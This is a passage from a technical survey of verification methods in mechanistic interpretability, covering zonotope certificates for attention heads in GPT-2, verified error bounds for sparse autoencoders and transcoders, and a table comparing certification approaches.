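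The simplest set gives each number its own range, which loses the connections between numbers. If x lies between −1 and 1, this method places x − x between −2 and 2, although x − x is always 0. A zonotope avoids the problem by writing every number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If x = a for an unknown a, then x − x = a − a = 0.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended this approach to attention heads. Attention scores are products of two quantities that both depend on the input, so they used a type of zonotope that can also track products such as a·b. They also made use of the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have weights in these ranges:

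0.5 to 0.7,  0.3 to 0.5,  0.2 to 0.4

The first token always gets the most attention, because the first and third weights add up to at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second. The ranges alone are not enough to show this, since they allow the second token to tie with the first at 0.5.

The researchers applied the method to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 0.1 and 0.10. Earlier research on the Mary and John task had classified both as duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the same word. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and let every number in every token's embedding change by up to 0.0005. They could prove that the most-attended token stayed the same in all 60 sentences for head 0.10, but in only one (1.7%) for head 0.1. With changes of up to 0.001, the figures were 95% for head 0.10 and 0% for head 0.1. At 0.002,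 they could not certify either head on any sentence.

Zhang and colleagues' data contain a hint of this difference, although they describe it as invisible when one inspects single inputs. On the unaltered sentences, head 0.10 attended to the expected token in all 60 cases and head 0.1 in only 36. A head whose attention is nearly tied between two tokens would give both results.

A missing certificate does not always mean that the head's attention can change. In GPT-2's first layer, though, the method is nearly exact. At 0.001 it certified 70.2% of the cases, and a search for counterexamples found none in 72.7%, so only about 2.5% remain undecided.

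These neighbourhoods allow changes of 0.001 to 0.002, only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest replacement of one token by another. The certificates therefore cover artificial embeddings close to the sentence, but no other sentence. In one experiment with BERT-tiny, a very small language model, Zhang and colleagues instead used a set containing five paraphrases of equal length and all mixtures of them, which was up to 3,500 times as wide. Across three such sets, one head kept its most-attended token in 43% to 57% of cases and the other in 0% to 57%, while the usual small neighbourhood had shown no difference between the two heads.

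The guarantee is weaker after the first layer. The description of the set grows with every layer, and sending it through one layer at a time certified nothing in GPT-2's second layer. Zhang and colleagues instead approximate all the earlier layers together by their slopes at the original input, then enlarge the set to allow for the approximation error. A strict formula for this error gives very large values, so they measure the error at sampled points and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 for BERT-tiny or 2 for GPT-2.

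The certificates for deeper layers are sound only if the sampling did not miss a much larger error, though Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound. In a small test model, the sampled value was at most 1.33% of the strict one, so doubling it still gives less than 3% of the strict value. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is encouraging but does not prove that the certificates are sound.

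The method also becomes less effective in larger models. In the second layer of GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, it certified 41% of cases, although the search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

### The gap between a model and its replacement network

The paraphrase experiments could show that SAE features are unstable, but not set a limit on the instability. Ladner and Althoff used verification to look for one. They first ask how far a replacement network can differ from the part of the model it imitates. For an SAE and a set H of activations, they look for the smallest δ such that

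every entry of h − SAE(h) lies between −δ and δ, for all h in H

For a transcoder, they compare its output with the output of the MLP layer.

Their method treats the subtraction as one large network and sends the set H through it. They try a value of δ, halve it if the verifier succeeds and double it if the verifier fails, then narrow down the range. A gradient search for the worst activation gives a lower bound, so the true worst case lies between that bound and the smallest δ verified. Checking one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The proof assistant Lean checked the steps they had added to an existing verifier.

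The gap widened in the later layers of all five language models. In GPT-2, the limit from the gradient search also rose, so the gap did not widen only because the verifier is conservative.

Ladner and Althoff retrained the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 with an objective that also penalises the size of the set of possible errors. This verification-aware training reduced the median bound by about 90%. It also lowered the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which makes the readings easier to inspect. But the remaining bound was about 50 per entry, while the entries of H typically varied by only 0.7 in either direction. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound was above 870.

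They also tested sets in which every entry could vary by the same fixed amount. The table gives the median δ for layer 6. Adversarial training here means training on the worst activations a search finds.

| Allowed change per entry | Original SAE | Adversarial training | Verification-aware training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
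| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

For the smallest change, retraining nearly tripled the bound. In such a tiny neighbourhood, δ probably depends mostly on how well the SAE reproduces the original activation. Retraining seems to have traded some of that accuracy for smaller errors further away.

The features people would read are much less secure than the 90% figure suggests. The verifier calculates a range for each feature's reading. One of the 20 strongest features is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible reading. After retraining, only two or three of the 20 passed this test. But the test is cautious because it considers each range separately, and there may be no single activation that gives one feature its lowest reading while raising 20 others enough to displace it.

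Another limitation is how they chose H. They ran paraphrases of each sentence through the model, recorded the activations at the relevant layer and drew the smallest box around them. The proof covers every activation in the box, but nothing guarantees that a new paraphrase will produce an activation inside it. To prove that it will, they would have to start from the input and show that each block's outputs fall within the box for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small.

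The largest model in these tests was Gemma 2 2B, with 2.6 billion parameters. SAEs that jump are harder to verify, as expected, since they have no Lipschitz constant. The SAE for Llama 3.2 1B keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features. When the paraphrases reworded whole sentences, the verifier typically could not rule 131,037 of the features in or out of the top 32. It still proved a median δ of 1.9 at layer 1, about ten times the limit from the gradient search.

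The table compares what the different methods certify.

| Method | Object certified | Perturbation covered | Guarantee | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | Answer of a smoothed classifier | Any small change to the image | 99.9% confidence | ResNet-50 |
| Anani and colleagues, pixels | Majority vote on a pixel's importance | Any small change to the image | 99.9% confidence | VGG-11 (133 million parameters) |
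| Xue and colleagues | Answer based on the listed features | Revealing more features | Strict | RoBERTa |
| Anani and colleagues, circuits | Majority vote on a component | Edits to the examples that define the concept | 99.9% confidence | GPT-2 Small (124 million) |
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | Agreement between circuit and model | Continuous ranges of inputs or patched values | Strict | Small vision models |
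| Zhang and colleagues | Most-attended token | Very small changes to all embeddings | Strict in the first layer, partly estimated later | GPT-2 Medium (355 million) |
| Ladner and Althoff | Gap between model and replacement network | Activations in a box around sampled paraphrases | Strict inside the box | Gemma 2 2B (2.6 billion) |

### Stable but uninformative

A constant explanation is perfectly stable, as with the measure of astuteness. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a replacement network that gives the same harmless features for every input, even when the model is doing something dangerous. A list of all 64 patches is also perfectly stable under Xue and colleagues' definition, because there are no more patches to reveal.

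The bound δ would be large for the constant replacement network, since a fixed output cannot match activations that vary. Ladner and Althoff therefore want a small δ before they trust any figure for feature stability. Even with a small δ, if each of GPT-2's 768 entries may be off by 0.1, the whole activation may be off by a distance of 2.8, and steep later layers could turn that into a different answer. Ladner and Althoff also warn that an SAE may have no feature for some unsafe concept, so its readings would never show it. The bound also doesn't cover the labels on the features, which come from a separate procedure.

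Stability can even be a sign that a component does little. Zhang and colleagues trained tiny transformers with two attention heads to find a repeated token. In the model they examined most closely, removing either head left accuracy on ordinary inputs at 100%. One head's attention barely moved when the input changed, while the other's shifted. The responsive head was more useful, because finding a repeated token requires attention that follows the input. Over 20 training runs, using the certificates to help choose which head to keep gave an average accuracy under attack of 84.5%, compared with 78.5% when the choice depended on gradient size. These models had only 1,218 parameters, so the numbers may not hold for real language models.

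Conversely, if a tiny change really redirects the attention of head 0.1 in GPT-2, no sound method can certify that a faithful description of that head is stable.
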